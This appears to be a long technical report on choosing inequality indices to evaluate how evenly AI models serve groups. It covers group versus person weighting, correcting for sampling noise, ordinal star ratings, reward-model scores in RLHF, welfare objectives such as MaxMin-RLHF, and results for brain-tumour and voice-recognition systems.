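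If the measures disagree, *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* (2013) advises decision-makers to define the outcome the same way throughout a comparison. This prevents an evaluator from measuring accuracy for one model and error for the next, but a developer could still compute both and publish whichever improved. The evaluator should therefore choose between accuracy and error before seeing the results.

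## Whether to count groups or people

Models A and B serve four groups of equal size, so counting each language once gives the same result as counting each speaker once. Real groups are rarely the same size. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.95 for a majority and 0.50 for a minority. If each group counts once, generalized entropy at α = 2 is 0.048. If each person counts once and the minority is 1 per cent of the population, the index is 0.0011, about 43 times smaller.

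At α = 2, the index is the variance divided by twice the squared mean. With equal group weights, the mean is 0.725 and the variance is 0.0506. When one person in a hundred scores 0.50, the mean rises to 0.9455 and the variance falls to 0.0020, because nearly everyone has the same score.

The population principle allows an evaluator to count either groups or people. It requires an index to stay the same when every entry in the list is repeated the same number of times. The list of people contains 0.95 ninety-nine times and 0.50 once, so the principle doesn't require it to give the same result as the list of groups.

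Counting people instead of groups changes the result much more than switching to another index in the same family. With equal group weights, the Theil index is 0.049 and the mean log deviation is 0.051. Counting people divides the first by 36 and the second by 30.

The weights can also determine which model ranks as more unequal. In the next table, the first language scores 0.60 in Model A and 0.70 in Model B, and the other three languages share the remaining speakers equally.

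| First language's share of speakers | Gini, A | Gini, B | Theil, A | Theil, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.0059 | 0.0106 |
| 25% | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.0133 | 0.0115 |
| 40% | 0.092 | 0.075 | 0.0183 | 0.0115 |

At 10 per cent, Model B is more unequal by both indices, and at 40 per cent, Model A is more unequal by both. At 25 per cent, where the languages are the same size, the two indices rank the models differently.

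### Arguments for each weighting

The main reason to count people is that people, not groups, benefit from a model. Speicher and colleagues also criticized earlier fairness measures for ignoring group sizes, even though overall accuracy depends on them. Counting people also keeps the result from depending on how finely the evaluator divides people who get the same service. If the evaluator splits the majority into ten dialects that all score 0.95, the group-weighted index falls from 0.048 to 0.010, although nobody's service has changed. The person-weighted index stays at 0.0011.

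The case for counting groups is that bad service is just as bad for someone whose group is small. The person-weighted index is also 0.0011 for a model that scores 0.905 for half the population and 0.995 for the other half. Few people would consider that as unfair as a model that fails a minority half the time. Gohar and Cheng similarly warned that a measure that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population may not protect small groups, even when their treatment is very unequal (reported by Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025, in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*).

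Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on the groups. Evaluators choose where to divide age bands and income brackets, so it is hard to justify giving each one equal weight. There is a stronger case for counting a language community or a legally protected minority as a unit.

*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) makes the choice adjustable by weighting each language by its number of speakers raised to a power τ. At τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, and at τ = 0 every language does. The paper uses these weights to average performance, so τ affects which languages would raise the average most if their technology improved. Near τ = 1 these were populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and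 values near 0 favoured very small ones such as North Sami and Warlpiri. The same weights would work in an inequality index. At τ = 0.5, the index for the majority and minority is 0.010.

These weights have a large effect on averages across all the world's languages. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) collected results for 62 languages across six tasks but averaged over 6,671 languages, giving a score of zero to any language without data. For named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text, average performance was 0.4489 when languages were weighted by their number of speakers and 0.0067 when all languages counted equally. The 60 languages with results for this task averaged about 0.75 under either weighting, so nearly all the difference comes from the languages with no data.

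Song and colleagues reported a Gini of 0.992 for the same task, counting each language once. If the 60 languages with results had identical scores, the Gini would still be 0.991. Adding another language at the same level would lower it by only 0.00015, however many speakers that language had. Counting speakers instead would give a Gini of at least 0.41, since about 41 per cent of people had a first language without results.

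*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, averages performance over speakers but computes the Gini over languages. This is legitimate, but readers need to know that the two numbers weight languages differently. Better performance in Hindi could raise the average considerably and barely change the Gini.

Counting people also requires deciding which people to count. Current users are the easiest to count, but people may stop using a model that serves them badly. Suppose the minority is 10 per cent of users and half of that minority leaves. The person-weighted index falls from 0.011 to 0.006, so the model appears fairer because people it served badly have left. Counting everyone who might use the model avoids this problem.

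### Drawing the groups

An evaluator can also change the result by merging groups. In an example from Howard and colleagues, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, and the Gini is 0.25 with the small-sample correction that GARBE uses. Merging the first two groups leaves two groups with 10 errors each and lowers the Gini to zero, so a developer could "cheat the system" by choosing convenient groups.

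This example works only because it uses counts of errors, which add up when groups merge. GARBE uses error rates. If each group had 100 comparisons, the rates would be 5, 5 and 10 per cent. Merging the first two groups would leave rates of 5 and 10 per cent and raise the corrected Gini to 0.33. The developer could hide the disparity only by merging the worst group with a better one, which would leave rates of 5 and 7.5 per cent and a Gini of 0.20.

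Speicher and colleagues proved a more general result for additively decomposable indices (Proposition 3.4). If an evaluator divides people by race and then by race and gender together, the between-group part can't fall, because each subdivision adds the inequality between the new subgroups' averages, which can't be negative. Once everyone is in a separate group, the between-group part equals total inequality. The result depends on counting people rather than groups, since splitting the majority into ten dialects lowered the group-weighted index.

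A rise in the between-group part therefore doesn't show that a model has become less fair if the evaluator has also used finer groups. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, because the number and sizes of ethnic groups differ from country to country. For income data, economists usually divide the between-group part by total inequality. To address this problem, Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, instead divided it by the largest value it could have with the same incomes and group sizes. They found this maximum by assigning the lowest incomes to the group with the lowest average, the next lowest incomes to the group with the next lowest average, and so on.

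Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 16 per cent of inequality in Brazil and 17 per cent in Panama by the usual method. As a share of the maximum, they were 20 per cent in Brazil and 36 per cent in Panama. Elbers and colleagues imagined a society of poor serfs and rich landlords in which luck begins to make incomes vary within each class. The usual share falls, even if the luckiest serf is still far poorer than the poorest landlord. The share of the maximum stays the same until the two classes' incomes overlap.

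The method also works for accuracy. Suppose each person in the majority and the minority asks the model one question and gets a right or wrong answer.

| | Minority is half the population | Minority is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Between-group part, α = 2 | 0.048 | 0.0011 |
| As a share of total inequality | 25% | 3.9% |
| As a share of its maximum | 67% | 22% |

In the second case, the between-group part would reach its maximum if the model got every minority question wrong. Dividing the between-group part by its maximum makes a small group's bad service much more visible. But the resulting ratio is still three times as high when the minority is half the population, so dividing by the maximum doesn't remove the effect of group size.

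Counting people can fail if the evaluator is actually counting accounts. Yaish and colleagues studied digital economies in which one person can hold wealth under several names. If two people have 10 each and one splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, the Gini rises from 0 to 0.30. They proved that no index that obeys the transfer principle can be immune to such splitting. A person who owns everything could divide it between two accounts equally or put 90% in one and 10% in the other. The transfer principle requires a higher index value for the second arrangement, even though the owner is the same.

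This theorem applies to totals that people can divide between accounts, such as LinkedIn's counts of site visits. Accuracy is a rate, so someone who gets right answers half the time should still get them about half the time on each of two accounts. Extra accounts then only give that person more weight.

A Gini calculated from group averages underestimates the inequality between people because it misses the differences within groups. *A simple correction to remove the bias of the gini coefficient* (2011) proposes an adjustment that needs only the number of people in each group. In European and American data, the adjustment removed a considerable share of the bias, and the remaining bias was larger when the variance was higher.

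### Inequality from sampling noise

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.80 for every group, and an evaluator tests it on 100 questions per group. The observed scores will differ by chance, so the Gini will be above zero. Its expected size follows from three steps:

- The standard deviation of each observed score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04.
- The difference between two independent scores is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2. The average absolute value of such a difference is 2 × 0.04 / √π = 0.045.
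- The Gini is the average gap divided by twice the mean, so it is 0.045 / 1.60 = 0.028.

If the evaluator uses error rates, the average gap is the same but the mean is 0.20, so the Gini is about 0.11. These figures assume many groups. With four groups, the plain Gini of accuracy would be about 0.021, because a quarter of the pairs match a group with itself. That is still nearly a third of Model A's Gini. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the noise. Lowering the noise to a Gini of 0.01 would take about 800 questions per group for accuracy and about 12,700 for error.

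Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects every common measure they examined, including the gap and ratio between the best and worst groups, the average distance from the mean, the variance and generalized entropy. The average distance is affected because positive and negative random errors don't cancel once the formula takes absolute values. In simulations with 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all the measures were too high on average. The bias grew with the number of groups, since each group then had fewer people. A model could therefore look more uneven across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if the true inequality was the same.

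For the variance, the size of the bias is known exactly. The expected variance of the observed scores is the true variance plus the average of the groups' sampling variances. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of that average:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σₖ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

Here K is the number of groups, Yₖ is the observed score of group k, and nₖ is its number of test items. Negative results are set to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers later used it to compare the results of separate studies. In the example where every group has a true accuracy of 0.80, noise gives an expected variance of 0.0016, and the correction removes nearly all of it. The estimated sampling variance is slightly too low, by a tenth for a group with ten items, but dividing by nₖ − 1 instead of nₖ fixes this. The Gini has no equally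 simple correction, because average absolute gaps don't add up the way variances do.

The evaluator also needs an interval around the corrected variance, and the usual method makes the bias worse. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Each new sample contains the noise in the original data as well as noise from the redrawing. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both, replacing Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ with

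Yₖ\*(1 − Yₖ\*) × (2/nₖ − 1/nₖ²)

where Yₖ\* is the group's score in the redrawn sample. They tested the estimators on 100 simulated groups with an average of 50 people each. The table shows how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true variance.

| Group sizes | True performance | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
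| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Adult income data and compared how often it correctly identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age without a correction, but included zero with the double correction. The corrected result doesn't show that the classifier served the groups equally, because the oldest age group was only 0.1 per cent of the test data, too few people to reveal much either way.

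The choice of weights also affects how noisy the index is. Counting groups equally gives the least reliable scores as much influence as the most reliable. Counting people reduces the influence of small groups' noisy scores, but it also hides any real failure to serve those groups. Some evaluators drop small groups, a practice Lum and colleagues criticise for further marginalising people who are already marginalised.

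### Tests and intervals for groups

Later work tests which groups differ, without first reducing their scores to one index. In *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023) developed a bootstrap for people who belong to several categories at once, such as a race, a gender and an age band. It resamples people, keeping each person's attempts together, because one person's errors tend to be related. For each new sample, it records the largest change in any category's error rate, and it uses those changes to set a single margin of error.

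For 13,160 people in a collection of police photographs, the overall false non-match rate was 2.96 per cent, and the method's margin gave a range of 2.02 to 3.90 per cent. The rates for white people (5.30 per cent) and women (5.66 per cent) were above this range.

In their simulations, using more categories increased the differences that could arise through chance. With 400 people, ten attempts each and a true error rate of 2.5 per cent, going from three categories to six raised the margin from 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The factor by which a category's rate could differ through chance rose much more, from about 3 to more than 500, because some categories had almost no errors.

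*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) defines a system as inequitable only if a group's error rate falls outside the range that chance would allow if all groups had the same rate. This reduces false alarms, but it makes unfairness to a small group hard to establish.

Ferrara and colleagues calculated how large a group must be for a difference in its treatment to be statistically significant. They compared the rate at which a group gets a favourable decision with the rate for everyone else, using a standard large-sample test when the counts were at least 30 and a Bayesian method otherwise. If an algorithm refuses 90 per cent of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the result to be significant. A group of 20 would not reach significance even if the algorithm refused every member. Evaluators should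 describe such a group as untested, not as fairly treated. They should also be careful with intervals for groups this small, because *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples.

### What to publish with the index

Evaluators should publish the group definitions and sizes that Howard and colleagues asked for, along with every group's score and an interval for it. They should also say whether the index counts groups or people. Readers can then recalculate the index with other weights, or merge groups to see how much the result depends on how people are grouped. It also helps to publish the index's expected value if all groups had the same true score, which a short simulation can estimate.

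Each group's definition should include how the evaluator assigned people to it. Companies often don't know their users' race or income, so they infer it from other information. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that estimates based on these inferences can be biased even in very large samples. The bias is small if the inferred probabilities of group membership are accurate and their errors are nearly unrelated to the outcomes.

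A group's share of the test items doesn't have to match its share of the population, so an evaluator can count people without testing small groups less thoroughly. Suppose a model scores 0.95 for the majority and 0.50 for a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and the evaluator has 10,000 questions to divide between them. If the test mirrors the population, the minority gets 100 questions, and the 95 per cent interval for its score runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. If each group gets 5,000 questions, that interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51, and the majority's score is still accurate to within 0.01. The evaluator can then weight the two scores by 99 and 1 per cent when calculating the index.

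## Whether preference satisfaction can be measured this way

Accuracy suits an inequality index because it counts correct answers. Developers also want to know how evenly a model satisfies people's preferences, for example whether it serves users who like brief replies and users who like long ones equally well. But satisfaction has no obvious unit to count, and an inequality index can't be meaningfully calculated from some of the numbers used as proxies for it.

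A relative index divides scores by their mean, so the scores need a meaningful zero, with 0.80 representing twice the benefit of 0.40. The transfer principle requires equal units, so that adding 0.05 to one score makes up for taking 0.05 from another. Scores must also be comparable between people, because under anonymity everyone who scores 0.60 counts as equally well served.

| Measure | Meaningful zero | Equal units | Comparable between people |
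|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | No | No | Only if people use the stars alike |
| Win rate: how often a person prefers the model's answer to a rival's | Yes, but 50% means parity | Yes, for counting wins | For wins, not for how much they matter |
| Agreement: how often a model correctly predicts a person's choice between two answers | Yes, but guessing gets 50% | Yes, for counting choices | For choices, not for how much they matter |
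| Reward model score | No | Only under assumptions about how people choose | Not if each group has its own reward model |

Win rates and agreement rates are frequencies, so an evaluator can compute a Gini coefficient from them as from accuracy. But they don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A model has a win rate of 100 per cent with a user who slightly prefers its answer every time, but only 60 per cent with a user who finds its answer far better six times in ten.

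### Rewards without a zero

Reward scores come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one advantage of comparisons over ratings is avoiding the inconsistent scores that experts often give to similar answers.

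Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which says that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, people choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88 per cent of the time. Adding a constant c to both rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^c, which cancels. The comparisons therefore can't reveal the constant.

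If a model's answers earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for three users, the Gini index is 0.222. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any predicted choice, but it lowers the Gini to 0.037. Subtracting 2 instead makes the mean zero, so the Gini is undefined, and subtracting 3 gives a Gini of −0.444.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change who is ahead or by how much, so anonymity, the population principle and the transfer principle still apply. Scale invariance has to be dropped, because no index that obeys the transfer principle can be both relative (unchanged when every score is multiplied by the same positive number) and absolute (unchanged when the same number is added to every score). Absolute indices such as the variance can still be used. The variance is 0.667 for both 1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13, and it is also additively decomposable.

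Absolute indices also fail if each group has its own reward model, because each model then has its own arbitrary constant. Rewards of 1 for one group and 3 for another could equally well be 2 and 2, or 5 and 3. The transfer principle can't be applied without knowing which group is worse served.

It is also doubtful that reward differences measure how much people care. Someone who chooses A over B 95 per cent of the time gets a reward difference of 2.94 between the two answers, and someone who chooses A 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. The first person may care more, or may only be more consistent. The differences depend too on the assumed pattern of noise in people's choices, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that other patterns lead to other training objectives.

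Developers can fix the constant by convention. *Foundations of Large Language Models* describes a penalty on the squared sum of the rewards, which pushes their total towards zero. This makes training more stable, but a mean near zero is the worst case for a relative index.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a relative index to the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one, which is more suitable because the constant cancels. Its family of fairness measures includes Jain's index, which equals 1/(1 + 2 GE(2)) and so falls as generalized entropy at α = 2 rises. An ordinary reward model gave noticeably different rewards to data about helpfulness and data about harmlessness, and adding the fairness measure to training made the rewards more alike. However, these results compare types of data, not people. A large difference between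 two answers' rewards also shows only that the reward model separates them clearly, not that anyone is satisfied with the better one.

A single reward model for everyone avoids the problem of separate constants, but its scores may not even rank answers correctly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports earlier proofs that an optimally trained linear reward model can rank answer B above answer A when everyone prefers A.

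### Ratings that only order outcomes

Star ratings have a different weakness. Five stars are better than four, but we don't know that the step from four to five is as large as the step from one to two. *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables* (Silber and Yalonetzky, 2021) gives an example in which two populations choose among three ordered categories. The first population splits 40, 20 and 40 per cent, and the second splits 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 gives both populations a mean of 2. Numbering them 1, 4 and 9 preserves the order, but the means become 4.8 and 4.4.

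Relabelling the ratings can also reverse a Gini ranking. Suppose half of one model's users give it one star and half give it two, while half of another model's users give it four stars and half give it five. The first model's Gini is 0.167 and the second's is 0.056. If five stars is counted as 10 instead of 5, the second model's Gini rises to 0.214, which makes it more unequal than the first.

Allison and Foster (2004) replaced the mean with the median, which stays in the same category however the categories are numbered. They also replaced the transfer principle with the median-preserving spread, which moves people away from the median category without changing which category it is. In *Inequality Measurement for Ordered Response Health Data*, Abul Naga and Yalcin (2007) describe one distribution as more unequal than another if a sequence of these spreads turns the second into the first.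 When two models have the same median rating, the more unequal one has at least as many users at or below each rating under the median, and at most as many at or below each rating from the median upwards.

Jenkins (2020), in *Comparing distributions of ordinal data*, points out that Allison and Foster's own index, the mean rating above the median minus the mean rating below it, still depends on the labels. Abul Naga and Yalcin's indices do not depend on the labels, and their parameters can give more weight to people below or above the median. These measures reach their maximum when half the people choose the lowest category and half the highest, so Jenkins describes them as measures of polarization.

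*Inequality with Ordinal Data* (Cowell and Flachaire, 2017) does without the median as well. It replaces each person's rating with a status, which is the share of people whose rating is the same or lower (or, in another version, the same or higher). Everyone has a status of 1 if all the ratings are equal, so 1 replaces the mean as the reference point. A parameter α sets how sensitive the index is to low status. At α = 0 the index is the average of −ln(status), much like the mean log deviation.

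The two approaches can disagree completely. The table shows the percentage of users who give each rating to two hypothetical models. The first index is Abul Naga and Yalcin's with equal weight on both halves, and the second is Cowell and Flachaire's at α = 0.

| Model | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Spread about the median | Inequality of status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
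| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Model D is Model C after a median-preserving spread, so D is more unequal by Allison and Foster's criterion. But C is more unequal by every Cowell–Flachaire index, because its users are divided among more levels of status. One-star users make up 40 per cent of D's population, so each has a status of 0.40, compared with 0.20 in C. Ranking C as more unequal seems wrong for an evaluator who worries about badly served users, since D has twice as many one-star ratings.

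*Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* (Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes, 2017) offers another substitute for the transfer principle. In a Hammond transfer, a worse-off person moves up and a better-off person moves down, each by any number of categories, as long as they don't pass each other. The gain doesn't have to equal the loss, so the principle needs no units. Moving half of D's one-star users up to two stars and half of its five-star users down to four produces C, so D is more unequal than C under this principle too.

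Rankings by status are often clear in practice. *Inequality comparisons with ordinal data* (Jenkins, 2020) compared life satisfaction in six countries and found that all Cowell–Flachaire indices ranked many pairs of countries the same way. But *Ordinal and Cardinal Measures of Health Inequality* found that rankings changed considerably between indices designed for ordered categories and standard indices applied to numbered ones, and relatively little with the weight given to different parts of the distribution. An evaluator with star ratings should therefore decide how to treat the categories before choosing a level of inequality aversion.

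### Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's

Even Hammond transfers rely on the assumption that a user who gives two stars is better served than a user who gives one, although the two may use the stars differently. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen set out which judgements about welfare depend on which comparisons between people. His method is to identify how far the scores can be rescaled without losing real information, and to accept only judgements that no such rescaling can change.

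| What is comparable between people | Rescaling that must not matter | Judgements it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate shift and multiplier for each person | Neither totals nor inequality |
| Gains and losses only | A separate shift for each person, one multiplier for all | Which option has the larger total |
| Levels only | Any order-preserving change, the same for all | Who is worst off |
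| Levels, gains and losses | One shift and one multiplier for all | Which option has the larger variance or absolute Gini |
| All of these, plus a zero | One multiplier for all | Which option has the larger Gini, Theil or Atkinson index |

Rewards from a separate model for each group belong in the second row at best, and only if the groups choose with equal consistency. Even then, they can be used to compute a total but not an inequality index.

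*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends total utility as the right target for RLHF by citing John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If users and society both choose rationally between gambles, society treats users symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every user is, then social welfare must be the sum of the users' utilities. Sen objected that these utilities describe how people choose under risk, and that the theorem doesn't show they measure welfare. The sum also ignores how utility is distributed, so utilities of 1 and 3 rank equally with 2 and 2.

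Sen argued that rough comparability is enough for many judgements about welfare between people, though sceptics often conclude that no such judgement is possible. For example, we can judge that other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero may have gained, without knowing the exact exchange rate between his welfare and theirs. An evaluator can likewise try a range of exchange rates between two groups' scores and report only the conclusions that hold across the whole range.

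Evaluators sometimes rescale each person's scores so that the worst available answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The scores then look comparable, but someone who barely cares which answer they get counts as much as someone whose health depends on it.

Surveys offer better evidence. *Poor health reporting*, a study of South Africans, found that poorer people used the rating scale differently from richer people and overestimated their own health, so health inequality may be greater than it appears. The study used anchoring vignettes, in which everyone rates the same fictional people and differences in the ratings show how each respondent uses the scale. Model evaluators could do the same by asking every user to rate the same few answers.

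*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) addresses the lack of units in satisfaction scores. A step from 6 to 7 may not mean the same to everyone, so the researchers asked people to choose between societies with different spreads of life satisfaction, without knowing where they themselves would fall. The choices show how much a person values each step, but not whether two people who answer 6 are equally satisfied.

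### Welfare objectives in alignment research

Alignment researchers have adopted welfare functions more quickly than the warnings about comparability. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) list social welfare functions among the tools that could make alignment fairer to groups, though they acknowledge that combining people's values into one reward is difficult.

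In *MaxMin-RLHF*, an influential early attempt, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted 72 per cent of the first group's choices but only 42 per cent of the second's, which is worse than chance.

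Their remedy was to learn one reward model per group. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains the models on their assigned users, and repeats. It then trains the language model in steps, each time on the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward, which is the Atkinson approach with unlimited aversion to inequality.

The minimum depends on the arbitrary constants. Suppose one version of a language model earns rewards of 1 from the first group and 3 from the second, and another version earns 2 from each. The second version has the higher minimum. Adding 2 to all the first group's rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but the first version now earns 3 from each group and the second earns 4 and 2, so the first has the higher minimum. The method needs some defensible way to set each group's zero.

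Chakraborty and colleagues also reported win rates against the original language model, which don't have this problem. On one dataset, their method won 57.5 per cent of comparisons for one group and 60.0 per cent for the other, while ordinary RLHF with the ten-to-one mixture won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. Their method lowers the Gini from 0.050 to 0.011 and both groups do better, so the improvement doesn't come from levelling down. But the size of the Gini depends on treating zero wins as the zero point. If the evaluator measures from parity at 50 per cent instead, ordinary RLHF scores about 5.1 and −4.9, and the formula gives a meaningless Gini of 26.

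Later work also reports results for the worst-served users. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates a robot and either 12 or 100 users who differ in how they want it to move, for example in its speed and energy use. Most existing methods left at least one user with almost no satisfaction, and the paper's method substantially raised the lowest satisfaction level. Researchers can define satisfaction exactly in a simulation, but not for real chatbot users.

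Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a welfare function much like Atkinson's to the collection of training data. A language model predicts which of two answers each persona, meaning a profile of an individual user, would prefer. Developers can afford true labels for only some of these comparisons, and the predictions serve as labels for the rest. The method decides whose labels to buy. It uses three stronger models to estimate where the predictions are wrong, then repeatedly picks the label that adds most to estimated welfare:

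Uᵢ = 1 − average of (p − y)² over persona i's comparisons

welfare = Σᵢ wᵢ (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(−5) / (−5)

Here p is the predicted probability that the persona prefers a given answer, y is 1 if the persona prefers it and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the persona's weight. The squared error, known as Brier loss, is zero for any comparison with a true label. The power of −5 corresponds to an inequality aversion of 6.

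The added 0.5 keeps the function finite at zero utility, but it breaks scale invariance. A small gain for a persona with utility 0.60 counts 4.3 times as much as the same gain for one at 0.90. If both utilities halve, the ratio falls to 2.8. Without the 0.5, the ratio would be 11.4 in both cases.

Even an aversion of 6 has little effect here because the utilities are close together. In the African collection of Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic preferences, the average utility before buying any labels was 0.819, and the worst-served tenth of personas averaged 0.771. A gain at the lower level counts only 1.25 times as much as one at the higher level. When Ding and colleagues changed the power from 1, which gives the plain average, to −5, the worst-served tenth gained just 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. Their main setting also doubles the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of personas. Compared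 with the plain average, this setting raised that group's utility by about 4 points but slightly lowered the utility of the worst-served tenth in most datasets.

The utilities are bunched together partly because of where the scale's zero lies. A model that always predicts 50 per cent has a utility of 0.75, and the worst-served tenth of personas started barely above that. Measured from 0.75, the average persona's utility was more than three times theirs. The utility of guessing also varies with the number of options. The second dataset, OpinionQA, has survey questions with three to five options, and uniform guessing has a utility of 0.60 on a question with five.

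Ding and colleagues tested the choice of labels on both datasets but trained language models only on four Roleplay collections. With true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons, their method closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in average utility between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. The best rival method closed 50 to 59 per cent, though in absolute terms it trailed by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Results after training differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the welfare function, so choosing which predictions to correct mattered more than the degree of inequality aversion.

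The utility measures how accurately a model predicts preferences, not how satisfied people are. A model could predict perfectly that someone likes short answers and still write long ones. The utility also tends to be lower for indecisive personas. If a persona would choose each of two answers half the time, even a perfect forecast of 50 per cent scores only 0.75, so the persona looks badly served.

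Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure satisfaction directly. They asked 13 people to rank answers by how well each suited a persona, without knowing which method had produced it. The new method and training on all the true labels had almost the same average rank (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but the new method's answers came first 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for training on all the true labels. The personas had synthetic preferences, so the raters weren't reporting the satisfaction of real users.

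## Whether the choice of index changes verdicts on real systems

Models A and B are hypothetical, and their scores make the indices disagree. If real systems rarely produce such scores, an evaluator could use almost any index. A few studies have applied several measures of inequality to the same systems, and others have published enough detail for anyone to do so. This evidence can show how often the measures disagree, but not which one is right. Determining that would require an independent ranking of the systems by fairness, and evaluators use an index because they don't have such a ranking.

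### Brain tumour models

*Fairboard* applied seven indices to 18 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. It scored each model's outlines for 576 patients in seven ways, such as how far they overlapped with an expert's, and did this for the whole tumour and three parts of it. Besides the Gini and Theil indices, it used:

- the Atkinson index at an aversion of 0.5
- generalized entropy at α = 2
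- a normalised coefficient of variation
- the Hoover index, which is the share of the total that would have to move to make all scores equal
- the Palma ratio, which divides the total held by the best-served tenth by the total held by the worst-served 40 per cent

The study combined all seven indices into one equity rank for each model and doesn't report how often they disagreed. Two of them, the normalised coefficient of variation and generalized entropy at α = 2, always rank the models in the same order because both rise whenever the ordinary coefficient of variation does. The combined rank therefore counts that ordering twice.

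For indices that can't handle zeros, *Fairboard* shifts all the scores in a list by the same amount so that the lowest becomes 0.000001. If a model already scores zero for some patient, this adds a millionth to every score and makes almost no difference at an aversion of 0.5. But if the lowest score is well above zero, the shift has a large effect. Model A's scores would become roughly 0, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, raising its Atkinson index from 0.007 to 0.25. The paper doesn't specify whether it shifts such lists.

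Its main finding about the indices is that more accurate models tended to serve groups more equally. One model from 2023 ranked first for both performance and equity. The same four models took the top four places whether equity made up 10 or 90 per cent of the combined score.

This is partly arithmetic, because all the indices in the study are relative. They fall when a better model raises every patient's score by the same amount, even though the gaps between patients stay the same.

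This objection applies less to two of the seven performance scores, which measure the distance between the model's outline and the expert's. Lower is better for these scores, so if a better model reduces every patient's distance by the same amount, the mean falls and the Gini rises. *Fairboard* reports the same general association for these scores, which is better evidence that the gaps between patients narrowed. The standard deviation of each model's scores would show how much they narrowed.

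The indices also share a large component, because some tumours are hard for every model to outline. After adjusting for age, diagnosis and other factors, the researchers attributed 31 to 72 per cent of the remaining variance to differences between patients and 4 to 22 per cent to differences between models. For example, outlines were worse for patients who had only had a biopsy than for those whose tumours surgeons had fully removed. An index computed over all patients includes such differences but doesn't show which patients are badly served.

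### Voice recognition systems

Dividing by the mean has the opposite effect when the scores are error rates. Chouchane and colleagues compared five voice recognition systems using GARBE, the Gini-based measure from the face recognition audit. The least accurate system had the lowest GARBE at every threshold they tried, which made it the fairest by that measure. They concluded that there was an apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

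They also published the false match and false non-match rates for each of nine nationalities, at the threshold where a system's two overall error rates are equal. These figures are enough to recalculate the three measures they compared. In the next table, both types of error have equal weight. A higher Fairness Discrepancy Rate means a fairer system, while lower values are fairer for the other two measures.

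| System | Overall error rate | Fairness Discrepancy Rate | Inequity Rate | GARBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERes2Net | 1.18% | 0.976 | 20.0 | 0.438 |
| CAM++ | 1.37% | 0.972 | 12.2 | 0.434 |
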